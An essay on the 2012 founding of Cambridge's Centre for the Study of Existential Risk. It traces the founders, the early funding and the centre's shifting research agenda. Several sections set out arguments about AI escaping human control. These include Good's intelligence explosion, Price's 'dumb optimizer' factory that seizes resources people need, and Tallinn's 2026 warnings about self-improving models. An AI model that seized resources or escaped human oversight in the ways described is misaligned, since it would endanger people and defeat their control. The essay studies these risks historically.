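# Martin Rees and the founding of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012

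## How three founders came to set up the centre

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its staff study threats that could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, and look for ways to make such events less likely. Its founders in 2012 were the cosmologist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build the internet telephone service Skype. According to CSER's *About us*, its research covers biological and environmental risks, artificial intelligence, and the general problem of managing extreme technological risk.

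### Existential risk, AGI and the intelligence explosion

In an interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's executive director for much of its early years, defined an existential risk as a threat that might wipe out humanity, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to flourish. Examples would include an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, or a nuclear war that left survivors on a planet where they could not rebuild.

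The founders used the term more narrowly. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, reserved it for catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", meaning those arising from human technology. He wrote that scientists had already studied natural risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes, fairly well, and that these were arguably minor beside the technological ones, where most of the uncertainty lay.

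Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to do the whole range of intellectual work that humans do. Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasted it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that could beat a grandmaster at chess but could not play checkers. The older idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who trained at Cambridge and worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. In 1965 Good reasoned that a machine able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind, and so would be the last invention people needed to make. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the new centre recalled that Good also thought the "survival of man" depended on building such a machine. Price told Sergay that Good had tried, half in jest, to put a money value on such a machine, and had added that "the sign is uncertain".

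### The founders before 2011

Rees, born in 1942, had held several senior posts in British science. He became Astronomer Royal in 1995 and Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, in 2004, and was president of the Royal Society, the national academy of science, from 2005 to 2010. He also sat in the House of Lords. His interest in catastrophe predated these posts. He was active in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student, and in the 1980s he took part in the Pugwash Conferences (CSER, 2021), which kept scientists on both sides of the Cold War talking to each other.

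In 2003 Rees published *Our Final Century*. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, quote its central contrast between most of history, when floods, earthquakes and pestilence did the worst damage, and the twentieth century, when people caused the greatest catastrophes. They also quote its best-known sentence, in which Rees put the odds that present civilisation would last to the end of this century at "no better than fifty-fifty". A collapse that left millions of people alive would still count as the end of present civilisation, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction, though readers have often taken it for something close to one.

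The book gave Rees a reputation for alarmism, and a student journalist, Dunn, asked him about it at Trinity in September 2011. In the resulting interview, *Extra-terrestrials and Extraordinary claims*, Rees explained that he thought the odds were so poor because humanity was putting more pressure on the environment and modern technology let small groups do more damage. He did not give AI as a reason. By then he had returned to these themes in his 2010 Reith Lectures for the BBC and in a short book, *From Here to Infinity*.

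Price, a philosopher eleven years younger than Rees, had meant to continue in pure mathematics until Hugh Mellor, a philosopher at Cambridge, encouraged him to change his mind. He wrote his doctorate on probability under Mellor. He spent most of his career in Australia, where he worked on causation, decision theory and above all time, and ran the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney. In 2011 Cambridge made him Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. Price noticed that the title was apt, because Russell had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war. Russell had also helped to start both of the movements in which Rees had been active.

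Tallinn, born in 1972, had a background in physics and had worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa before Skype. He sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company and was looking for something to do when, in 2007, he came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, predicting that superintelligent machines would end the human era. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings, more than a thousand pieces, put them in order on his phone and spent most of a year reading them. He then arranged to meet Yudkowsky, talked with him for four hours, and gave $5,000 to the institute where Yudkowsky worked. After that he began travelling and giving talks on the subject.

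### From Copenhagen to Cambridge

Tallinn gave one of those talks at a conference on the nature of time, held by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) from 27 August to 1 September 2011, first on a chartered ship out of Bergen and then in Copenhagen. Price was on the organising committee. On 30 August Tallinn told the participants that an artificial intelligence superior to humans might wipe out humanity. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder described the talk on her blog the next day, in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She reported that Tallinn had no doubt such a machine was coming soon and wished more people would think about the danger. She expected it to take much longer, admitted that she was "not taking this very seriously", and asked why anyone should mind if a more intelligent species took over. In a reply to a reader, though, she conceded that Tallinn was raising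 a good point.

According to Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, Price and Tallinn were sharing a taxi to a conference dinner when Price asked Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, what he did these days. Tallinn said that he spent a lot of his time trying to make people take the risk from AI seriously. He thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. The university's announcement said he held this view in his "pessimistic moments", and Price has also said that Tallinn is not always so gloomy. Price was impressed that the estimate came from someone in the software business with his "feet so firmly on the ground".

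The university later called this a chance meeting. The two men shared the taxi by chance, but their presence at the same conference was less accidental, since it was a gathering of FQxI members and selected guests that Price had helped to organise. The exact day of the ride is uncertain. In Price's account, he learned during the ride what Tallinn worked on, so it probably came before the talk, unless Price missed the talk.

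Price was then on his way to his new job at Cambridge. He knew Rees a little through the philosophy of cosmology, and was aware of his writing on technological risk. Some months later he told a Cambridge colleague he had seen that he might bring Tallinn and his contacts together with Cambridge and set up "some kind of centre" there (Crane and Price, *Tim Crane and Huw Price Interview Transcription*). So the idea of a centre, rather than a lecture or a network, seems to have been Price's, and he had it early. He talked to Rees after arriving in October 2011 and found him very interested. They planned a public lecture by Tallinn, which would let all three meet.

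Tallinn gave the talk on 1 February 2012 at Corpus Christi College, as a guest of the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). *The intelligence stairway* (2012), CSaP's notice for the event, advertised a talk on evolution, AGI and the intelligence explosion, and every place was booked in advance. The journalist John Naughton, who had expected to hear about internet telephony, described the talk in *Are we really "evolution's biggest mistake"?*. He found the audience "intrigued but unconvinced". One listener, who was sceptical and almost derisive, thought Tallinn put far too much weight on Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as evidence of how well computers now understood people. A colleague wrote to Naughton afterwards that ordinary insecure software was the more urgent danger and that AGI was a distraction from it.

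*The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012), CSaP's own friendly report of the evening, got the idea slightly wrong by explaining AGI as machines with self-awareness. Tallinn's worry does not depend on self-awareness. As Price put it to Crane, the machine might be a very capable optimiser with nothing like human goals.

This lecture made possible the meeting at which, according to Hebden, the founders agreed to establish the centre. Price also took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to thank him for Skype, which kept them in touch with distant grandchildren. During the spring and summer the three worked under the name Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. Price told Crane that they had an advisory board and were looking for money, which he was "pretty sure" they would find. A website followed in June, and the university announced the plan on 25 November 2012.

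### What "founded in 2012" means

The university was careful to say only that the three men had come together to "propose" a new centre, which had no staff, premises or long-term money. Two months later the New York Times still described Price as a co-founder of "the project to establish" it. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's later case study for the national assessment of research, dates the founding to November 2012. CSER itself celebrated ten years in December 2021, counting from the taxi ride. The usual date of 2012 rests on an agreement among the three men in February and a public announcement in November, neither of which created an institution.

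After the centre was announced, Price approached the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, about raising money together. In January 2013 they applied to the European Research Council for a grant to fund a first research programme for five years. Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta jointly led the bid. By late summer it had passed two rounds of selection, and a final decision was due at the end of the year.

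In the meantime, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host the centre and offered logistical support. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed to manage the centre for six to twelve months alongside his job at FHI in Oxford. A donation from Tallinn paid for a fraction of his time, and FHI could use that money to hire part-time cover. The donation was also to pay for lectures, workshops, publicity and writing further grant applications. Ó hÉigeartaigh, working part-time, was the centre's only staff member in 2013. Hebden says he joined in November 2012, which looks several months too early, since Price contacted FHI only after that month's announcement. Cambridge's own record of his employment begins in April 2015.

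If the centre had won the European grant, it would have hired a full research team in the spring of 2014, but no such team arrived then. In April 2015 Hebden wrote that the centre "isn't really there", at least as a physical place, though Ó hÉigeartaigh had by then raised enough from grants and individual donors to fund three researchers. The first postdocs started in September 2015, almost three years after the announcement.

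It is unclear how much Tallinn gave at the start. University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* mentions a "generous donation" but no sum, and The Independent called it "seedcorn money". Only Popular Science gave a figure, reporting in 2018 an initial outlay of "close to $200,000". The magazine did not explain where the figure came from or whether Tallinn paid it all at once, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. The figure is consistent with what the money had to cover. It could pay for a part-time manager and a programme of events for a while, but it could not support a research group, and CSER later announced two more private donors who were building on his donation.

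### Who supplied what

Tallinn's worry started the conversation, and he paid for the first steps. At the anniversary in 2021, he said that the study of existential risk had lacked funding, talent and reputation in 2011. He could help with funding himself, but he needed other people to give the field a reputation.

Price has described his own part modestly, calling himself a "catalyst between these two activists" in the New York Times and an "enabler" to Sergay. He seems to have done more than that. He thought of the centre, spoke to Rees, approached Oxford and argued the case in the press, and nearly all the quotations in the university's announcement are his. He was less alarmed about AI than Tallinn, as he told both Crane and his American readers.

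Rees is the most famous of the three and the hardest to assess. The announcement does not quote him, but describes him as a former Master of Trinity and president of the Royal Society who had written two books on the subject. Price told Hebden that the founders had filled their advisory board with highly respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness", and having a former president of the Royal Society at the head of the project served the same purpose. Rees had also been making the general case for almost a decade before Tallinn came to Cambridge, which made the centre hard to dismiss as a software millionaire's private fear. But Lalitha Sundaram, one of the early postdocs, worried that Rees's name would lead outsiders to see the centre as a vanity project, another way for him to publish books.

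Rees had a motive besides AI. He had long pressed Cambridge to take up large policy questions, and he later told Sergay that the centre's value lay in the university's "convening power", its ability to gather leading experts and have them sort real dangers from science fiction. What he did in the winter of 2011–12 is much less clear. Price records that Rees was interested, but not what he said or what conditions, if any, he set. Neither Price nor Hebden mentions who asked Stephen Hawking, Rees's Cambridge contemporary, to join the advisory board, though Rees would be a natural guess.

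Tallinn remembered that one founder wanted a centre with strong links to the British government, another wanted it to raise the profile of existential risk in the world, and the third wanted a place for "hardcore" academic research. CSER's account of the anniversary does not identify which founder wanted which.

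## How Tallinn's concern about AI shaped the agenda

Tallinn came to Cambridge with a worry about AI that he had taken largely from Good and Yudkowsky, and Price turned it into a philosophical argument. The two men gave a short version of the argument in the university's November 2012 announcement. Price gave a longer version, mostly his own, in his New York Times essay two months later.

### The argument

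According to the University of Cambridge, Tallinn held that humans had taken control of the future after four billion years of natural selection, and that their technology now shaped it more than evolution did. He and Price argued that because matter can think inside something as small as a human skull, there must be a limit to the complexity that thinking requires. Computing power was doubling about every two years, and they thought it irresponsible to assume that computers would never reach that limit. The critical point might come when computers could write programs and develop technology as well as people do. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could then leave humans permanently behind.

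The step about doubling is weak because it concerned the power of chips. A chip as powerful as a brain is no use without a program that makes it think, and nobody could predict from a graph of computing power when that program would be written.

In the essay Price relied much less on hardware. He compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji, a single peak on which people have lived for hundreds of generations and from which they dominate the country around it. His argument has three propositions:

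1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are products of biological constraints and accidents. A brain has to fit through a birth canal, for instance, and run on very little energy.
2. That intelligence is nevertheless essential to people. It makes them more or less what they are, and it accounts for their success.
3. Technology is likely to offer ways round the biological constraints, either by altering human minds or by producing machines with comparable abilities.

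If all this is right, the one thing that has stayed fixed throughout human history may begin to change. Price was unsure whether "we" would then be humans living under superior machines, humans with extended minds, or something posthuman. He saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through in reasonable shape, though he did not conclude that disaster was likely.

Price admitted in passing that culture, as well as biology, may have helped give humans their power over the world. This deserves more weight than he gave it, because one person without inherited knowledge controls very little, so a machine that only equalled one person would be no rival to the species. But a machine could learn from what people have written down, and its owners could run many copies of it, so the role of culture probably only delays the danger.

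Price used two illustrations to explain why a more capable machine would do harm, which the three propositions do not explain. He told the university that gorillas are dying out "not because humans are actively hostile towards them" but because humans arrange the environment to suit themselves. In the essay he described "dumb optimizers", machines with very simple goals. For example, an automated factory that makes IKEA furniture might work out that it could raise its output enormously by taking over resources people need to survive.

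Both illustrations show that a machine could be dangerous without malice. The factory is "dumb" only in its aims, since it would have to be clever enough to seize those resources and keep them when people objected. People also have some influence over what their machines are built to do, which gorillas never had over humans. The question of whether people can use that influence well enough is now known as the control problem. Price illustrated what failure would look like but gave no particular reason to expect it.

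### Price's replies to the sceptics

Price expected readers to balk at the idea of machines as intelligent as people, and some to object that it has no clear meaning because nobody can say what intelligence is. He advised them to think instead about what intelligence does. Humans control their environment much better than other species do, and he asked whether machines might one day do so better still. In *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, a reader on LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, found nothing in the essay that was new to the forum. The reader recognised Price's refusal to define intelligence as a technique called "tabooing".

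The reply answers the complaint about meaning, but it depends entirely on the word "control", and Price was too hasty about what that word covers. He wrote that machines clearly control things already, since they drive cars. A self-driving car controls its speed and steering, but someone else chooses the destination. Human dominance over other species is a far broader kind of control, and it includes defeating rivals that resist.

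Other sceptics think that minds and computers differ fundamentally. In his best reply, Price supposed that computers would never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, and asked why they would need to in order to control the planet more effectively than people. A sceptic could still answer that computers lack something more useful, such as common sense or the ability to carry out a long plan.

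Price had a further two-part argument against that sceptic. One part, which he called "the blow to the head", was that the brain produces most of human intelligence and can be examined, and that anyone who understood it would know in principle how to do the same thing artificially. He allowed that biology might already have reached some maximum, or that people might never work out how the brain does it, but he asked whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on either possibility.

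With that question Price moved from how likely the danger is to how much is at stake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and an adviser to the centre, later reasoned in a similar way. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) records his view that nobody needed a proof, only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". But if the stakes are high enough, almost any remote possibility can look urgent. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's (2024) history of research on existential risk, describes a well-known puzzle of this kind called Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims he can create immense suffering and threatens to do it unless you do as he asks. He is almost certainly lying, yet by a simple calculation of expected value you should obey.

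Price mostly avoids this difficulty because he asked people to invest only "a little of our intellectual resources" in the problem. Even a small chance of catastrophe could justify paying a few researchers, though it would take a good deal more to justify stopping the technology.

The other part, "the blow from below", challenges Price's opponents to say how far up the mountain they think machines can climb, for example to the level of our fish ancestors or of the early mammals. Wherever they drew the line, they would have to say what biology did next that no machine could do, and Price had no idea what the answer could be. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks such machines are impossible. It is less fair to someone who only doubts that engineers will build them this century, since that person need not name any barrier. Price also pictured machines climbing in the same order as evolution,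 but computers played grandmaster chess long before they could find their way around as well as a rat.

Price thought his two arguments also answered people who were reassured by AI's record of broken promises. The arguments do show that past failure doesn't prove AI impossible, but they give little help with timing, which was Hossenfelder's doubt in Copenhagen.

Price had "not yet seen a strong case" for being quite as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi. He preferred Tallinn's comparison with a seat belt, which is worth wearing even if an accident is unlikely and even though belts occasionally make things worse. Price's essay was almost entirely about AI, but he told readers that people who took these dangers seriously disagreed about which was most pressing. He mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who worried most about designer bacteria and found the risk from AI comparatively far-fetched.

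### AI in the documents of 2012

The founders' joint statement of 2012 is more even-handed than Price's essay. It lists AI alongside biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and the possible extreme effects of climate change, without ranking them. Each of the three founders could sign it whatever he privately feared most.

The university's announcement contains a similar list, but its wording, "bio and nanotechnology to extreme climate change and even artificial intelligence", makes AI sound like the surprising item. Yet about twelve of its twenty paragraphs concern machine intelligence or Tallinn's reasons for worrying about it. It opens with the machine Good described in 1965, and Price warns of a possible "Pandora's box" moment with AGI. It mentions biotechnology and nanotechnology without explaining them. The emphasis on AI is probably because Price, who had come to the subject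 through Tallinn, was the one explaining it. Rees, who thought other risks more pressing, appears only in a paragraph about how the founders met.

CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?*, dated 5 August 2012, already emphasised AI and reported that some commentators wanted to treat it like a suspicious package. The article also quoted the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who, when asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, replied, "Yes, but only briefly." Readers who discovered the project through these articles could reasonably have thought it was a centre about AI, although the founders had not committed to that focus.

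### What the money paid for

AI was less prominent in the research plans. CSER's January 2013 application to the European Research Council was titled "A New Science of Existential Risk", which names no technology. It failed in the final round, although CSER reported that the reviewers had ranked it highly. A bid to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council later that year also failed despite a high ranking. The centre carried on with Tallinn's seed donation and gifts from Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an angel investment fund in New York. CSER did not announce that any of their money was restricted to AI.

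According to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), Tallinn was also one of five founding members of the Future of Life Institute, which opened that May. The institute later paid for an AI research centre that Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran jointly from Oxford and Cambridge.

On 22 March 2015 CSER (2015) finally advertised for up to four full-time postdocs. They were to work on "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk", which, according to CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher*, would last two years. In a reminder to applicants, Sean OH and Ryan (2015), in *One week left for CSER researcher applications*, listed three projects that were ready to begin:

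- the ethics and evaluation of extreme technological risk, with Partha Dasgupta;
- horizon-scanning, the systematic search for emerging threats, with William Sutherland;
- responsible innovation, with Robert Doubleday and the Centre for Science and Policy.

Applicants could suggest projects of their own, so there was room for AI, but none of the ready-made projects was about it.

A much larger grant followed that autumn. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists it as $2,744,668 for three years from 1 October 2015, with Price as director. The project summary clearly reflects Tallinn's argument. According to the summary, new technologies might put the power to do catastrophic harm into very few hands, but AI is the only one described as a technology that might take that power "out of our hands altogether".

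Even so, the grant was for a general method of managing extreme risks. In October the University of Cambridge (2015) announced four more postdoctoral posts, divided among three sub-projects. The advertisement for one of them, CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, lists AI last among four examples of technology that can be used for good or ill, after nuclear power, bioengineering and geoengineering.

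The foundation's page for the grant lists eight pieces of research. One is clearly about AI and two are about biotechnology. Another two are about whether someone who is still deliberating can predict what she will choose, a question in decision theory. Price later ran workshops on decision theory and the future of AI, so counting only the one clearly about AI may slightly understate AI's share.

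AI was more prominent in the lecture programme. The monthly seminars began in January 2015 with a talk by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch on risky experiments with pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The recordings in the University of Cambridge's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) include at least three talks on AI over the next five months. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College spoke in February on an approach to AI risk, Russell gave a public lecture in May, and in June the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asked whether human-level AI was "looming or illusory".

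Russell's subject was by then in the news. His abstract, in CRASSH's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015), begins with recent dire warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. He acknowledged that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed these warnings, and said he would argue that the field needed a fundamental change of direction. Lectures cost little and, unlike three-year posts, can follow public interest, so they are a poor guide to what the centre meant to study.

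The largest sum went to AI, but to a new centre rather than to CSER. On 3 December 2015 Cambridge announced a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust to fund a Centre for the Future of Intelligence for ten years. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), the proposal was developed at CSER and its host, CRASSH, but the new centre was to be independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, named Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as its leaders, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College and Berkeley.

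The grant was more than five times the size of Templeton's in dollars. The centre it funded had a wider scope than Tallinn's concern, as it was to study both the opportunities and the dangers of AI, in the short and long term. Price became academic director of both centres. Having a separate centre for AI perhaps made it easier for CSER to keep studying all the risks on the founders' list.

By 2019 AI was one of the centre's four research areas, alongside biological risks, the global environment, and the management of extreme technological risk in general (CSER, 2019). In January of that year, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues ran a workshop featuring more than twenty papers on AI safety at a leading AI conference.

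Of the six publications the University of Cambridge chose to represent the centre's research in the national assessment, two were on the environment and one, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), was on AI. This joint report with FHI concerned what people might do with AI, such as mounting cyberattacks or manipulating information, so it had little to do with Tallinn's fear of a machine beyond anyone's control. The university credited the report with influencing OpenAI, which delayed publishing some of its results in early 2019. Cambridge had an interest in claiming such effects, because the assessment rewarded them.

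Beard and Torres see a similar change across the whole field. They write that earlier researchers tended to concentrate on the most dramatic dangers of AGI, while more recent ones have looked at nearer risks and at how disasters spread through connected systems. Beard saw part of this change as a member of CSER's staff.

### The forecast and the warning in 2026

Price told the university that intelligence might escape the constraints of biology "this century or next", or by about 2200. In *We need the best of human intelligence* (Price, 2016), he reported that most AI specialists thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100. By late 2026 both dates look very late. AI systems now help to develop their own successors, the step Good's intelligence explosion depends on. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in an interview summarised by Reed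 (2026) that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Price was not wrong, since his range included such a date, but a reader who relied on it in 2012 could easily have thought there were many decades to prepare. Tallinn, who had no doubt in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* that the machine would come "in the near future", has so far been the better guide to timing, though his claim about what happens next remains untested.

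Tallinn has not softened his concern about AI. In a BBC interview reported on 5 December 2026, he was asked what could happen if nobody stopped AI from escaping human control. According to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026), he expected "the extinction of humanity within a few years". His prediction depends on that condition, which the headline omits.

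Tallinn's reasoning has hardly changed since 2012. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) summarises his argument that AI's abilities are growing exponentially because people increasingly use AI to develop it further, and that models could begin to improve themselves without human help. The idea of a self-improving machine dates from the 1960s and was still speculative in 2012, but Tallinn can now point to a process that has begun, though the systems involved still work with human developers.

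Tallinn's view of what should be done about AI has changed a great deal. The founders of CSER asked for research. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026) reports that Tallinn now wants governments to temporarily halt the training of new models while people keep using existing ones and researchers develop stronger safeguards. He considered it progress that the Trump administration had blocked the public release of one of the most advanced models made by the AI company Anthropic.

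Price's seat-belt argument justifies funding a research centre even if the chance of disaster is small, but to justify a worldwide halt to AI training, Tallinn has to show that the danger is both near and fairly likely. He is also a major investor in Anthropic, which leaves him open to the charge of helping to fund what he fears, although a halt could cost him a good deal of money.

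## What Rees said about AI and other risks

In his interviews, lectures and papers from 2012 to 2014, Rees argued that people neglect a class of disasters, and he gave AI as one example among several. He did not set out a case about AI comparable to Tallinn's or Price's. Readers have to infer how he ranked it against the other risks from passing remarks, some made to interviewers who mainly wanted to talk about robots.

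### Interviews and lectures, 2012–2014

One of the earliest interviews was with io9, a science and science fiction website, in 2012, when the founders still used the name Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. The interviewer asked Rees which technology worried him most. He said it would be premature to pick one threat over another because "we just don't know", and he hoped the new centre's work would make the answer clearer. The article mentions an AI that could do catastrophic damage and "grey goo", microscopic machines that consume everything around them. Both examples are in the reporter's paraphrase, so they are poor evidence of what Rees had stressed.

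The interviewer also asked whether Rees had changed the 50/50 odds of humanity's survival that the site said he gave in 2003. "It's about the same," Rees said, adding that he was still concerned about something that would "significantly set back civilization". Although he was asked about survival, his answer concerned a setback and, like the original sentence in *Our Final Century*, gives no odds of extinction. The same confusion appears in Yetman (2026), *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, which quotes Rees's sentence about "our present civilisation" correctly but under a headline about humanity.

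The day after the university announced the centre, Rees told New Scientist that the founders were talking about "threats to our very existence stemming from human activity". The magazine's article, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), lists robots that escape human control first, but the reporter wrote the list, and Rees may have had a different order in mind.

Rees listed several risks on *On the Media*, an American radio programme about journalism. According to the WNYC Studios transcript, he named nuclear war, bioterror, pandemics, cyberterrorism and climate change before adding that "perhaps computer networks will develop a mind of their own". He said this might or might not be science fiction. When the presenter, Brooke Gladstone, asked for his lowest-probability existential risk, he replied, "I hope the runaway computer catastrophe is no probability, but I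 don't know." This is hardly an estimate, but he chose AI when he could have named any risk, and he said later in the conversation that the risks journalists like best "may be the least probable ones". He probably did think a runaway computer less likely than the other risks on his list.

In March 2013 Rees made his general argument in an editorial in the journal *Science*. CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013) reproduces the opening, in which he warns that real catastrophes could arrive as unexpectedly as the 2008 financial crisis and do far more harm. He wrote there that some imagined scenarios might be science fiction and others "disquietingly real", but did not say which.

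Rees was a little more specific in *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, an interview for the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2014. He started with the small chance of extreme warming, then turned to new technologies with the potential for "error or terror", meaning catastrophe by accident or by malice. He mentioned cyberattacks and breakdowns in communications. Then, "more speculatively", he asked what might happen if people created an AI smarter than themselves. He also treated as speculative the possibility that hobbyists who write computer viruses today might synthesise lethal biological ones at home in a few decades, so the interview doesn't prove that he ranked AI below biology.

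The three founders gave a public lecture together at Cambridge on 26 February 2014. The university's abstract for the lecture described threats that "our own technological developments" might pose to human survival, but did not single out any technology. A month later, Whitehead reported on the centre in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* and quoted Rees as saying that the main threats "now come from people, not from nature". All three founders agreed on that, so they could lecture on it together without settling which human invention was the most dangerous.

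### The case for studying improbable disasters

Rees's argument for the centre started from the neglect of catastrophic risks. He told Gladstone that people in rich countries worry about train crashes and carcinogens in food, while hardly anyone thinks about disasters that are improbable but so serious that "even one occurrence is too many". Few people worked on such risks, and Bostrom told io9 that the Cambridge project, if it succeeded, might increase the total effort going into humanity's long-term future by "maybe one fifth".

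Rees compared guarding against these risks to buying house insurance, which people do without expecting a fire. At Davos he used the same comparison to explain why people neglect the risks, since householders are also tempted to skip the premium. He argued that imagining a disaster in advance can help to prevent it. In an example he borrowed from the statistician Nate Silver, nobody recognised the warning signs when a student behaved suspiciously at a flying school before the attacks of 11 September 2001, because nobody had really thought about people flying planes into buildings.

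He also thought such disasters were becoming more likely. Food, finance and electricity now depend on worldwide networks, and technology lets a few people do enormous damage. He said on the radio that in a global village "the village idiot" can have "a global reach". In *Existential Risks*, a long paper for a conference of the pontifical academies in May 2014, Rees wrote that nuclear weapons need large special-purpose facilities. But millions of people were already acquiring the means to mount a cyberattack, and before long millions would be able to misuse biotechnology too. He added that a city would quickly stop working without electricity, and that its supermarket shelves would be empty within a couple of days if supplies stopped.

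The comparison with insurance justifies spending something on every danger on Rees's list, but it is much less help in deciding how much to spend on each. A household can judge a fire premium because insurers have records of many fires. Nobody has such records for engineered pandemics or runaway machines, and Rees himself said that experts differed widely about both the probabilities and the impacts. Likewise, his favourite maxim, that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable, answers one bad reason for dismissing a risk but doesn't show that the risk is real.

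In Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank* (2015), Rees said the centre would have justified its existence if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by "one part in a million". With more than seven billion people alive at the time, cutting the chance of extinction by that much would save about seven thousand lives on average, which is very good value for a small research centre. But nobody could ever measure a cut that small, and the calculation gives the same result whether the researchers study viruses, AI or asteroids.

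If the worry is that individuals can do great harm without a government or a large factory behind them, as in Rees's example of the village idiot, then biotechnology and hacking deserve more attention than a simple list of risks would give them. The argument applies less to the AI that worried Tallinn, which would be dangerous even if its owners were sensible and well-meaning.

AI risk, on the other hand, was more neglected. In 2012 a great many epidemiologists and public health officials were working on infectious disease, while only a handful of people studied how to control a machine cleverer than its makers. A few extra researchers can usually achieve more on a problem that hardly anyone studies than on one that already has thousands of researchers. The centre might therefore have done most good by working on AI first, even if Rees was right that a biological disaster was more likely.

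His 2014 paper makes another argument that is in tension with putting biology first. Rees admitted that the disasters he had described were extreme but "wouldn't wipe us all out", so they were not strictly existential. He explained why the difference matters with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a disaster that kills 90 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Some people would call the second about 10 per cent worse, going by the number of deaths. Others would call it incomparably worse, because it also prevents the existence of everyone who would have lived later. Rees wrote that anyone who takes the latter view should agree that existential catastrophes deserve more attention than they get, even at odds of a billion to one against.

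A reader who followed that advice would shift effort from pandemics, which usually leave survivors, to risks that might leave none, which for Tallinn meant AI. Rees took his examples from physics, such as the fear that a particle accelerator might turn the Earth into "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter. He found this reassuringly unlikely, since cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for a very long time. But being willing to act on a billion-to-one risk raises the problem of Pascal's mugging again, because someone can claim odds like that for almost any story.

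Rees recognized some of this difficulty. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson on "the hidden cost of saying no", meaning that forbidding a risky experiment may sacrifice a great benefit. He had no formula for weighing such risks against the benefits, and he presented the centre partly as a way to find out which risks were credible enough to need one.

### Where he ranked AI

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the clearest early account of the founders' differences in a November 2012 comment on a LessWrong post by betterthanwell (2012), *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*. He was then a project manager at FHI and had no official role at CSER, but was in touch with its founders. He wrote that Tallinn and Price were very concerned about AI, whereas Rees "currently considers biological risks his no.1 concern", though he added that this did not mean Rees was unconcerned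 about AI. Price likewise said that Rees's work gave the most attention to biotechnology.

Both men were describing Rees's opinion, and he later confirmed it. He told Scientific American that bioerror and bioterror "rank highest on my personal risk register for the medium term", by which he meant 10 to 20 years, because he thought biologists could no longer police themselves. In the 1970s, the pioneers of molecular biology had met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. By 2015 the field was more global, competitive and commercial, and Rees feared that whatever could be done would be done "somewhere by someone". On AI, he only reported that experts disagreed. Some expected a machine with human-level abilities and its own goals before the middle of the century, while others thought this so remote that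 people should worry about military drones instead.

The words "medium term" matter because a risk's rank depends on whether it is judged by probability, severity or urgency. Judging by his answer to Gladstone, Rees seems to have rated the probability of an AI catastrophe low. He rated its severity much higher. In his 2014 paper, he imagined a network that could "develop a mind of its own and threaten us all", and he repeated Good's argument about the last invention. He treated cyberattacks and engineered viruses as more urgent, describing them as dangers of the present or the next 20 years and leaving AI to a later passage on the middle of the century and beyond. He noted that computers still could not match a three-year-old at telling a dog from a cat.

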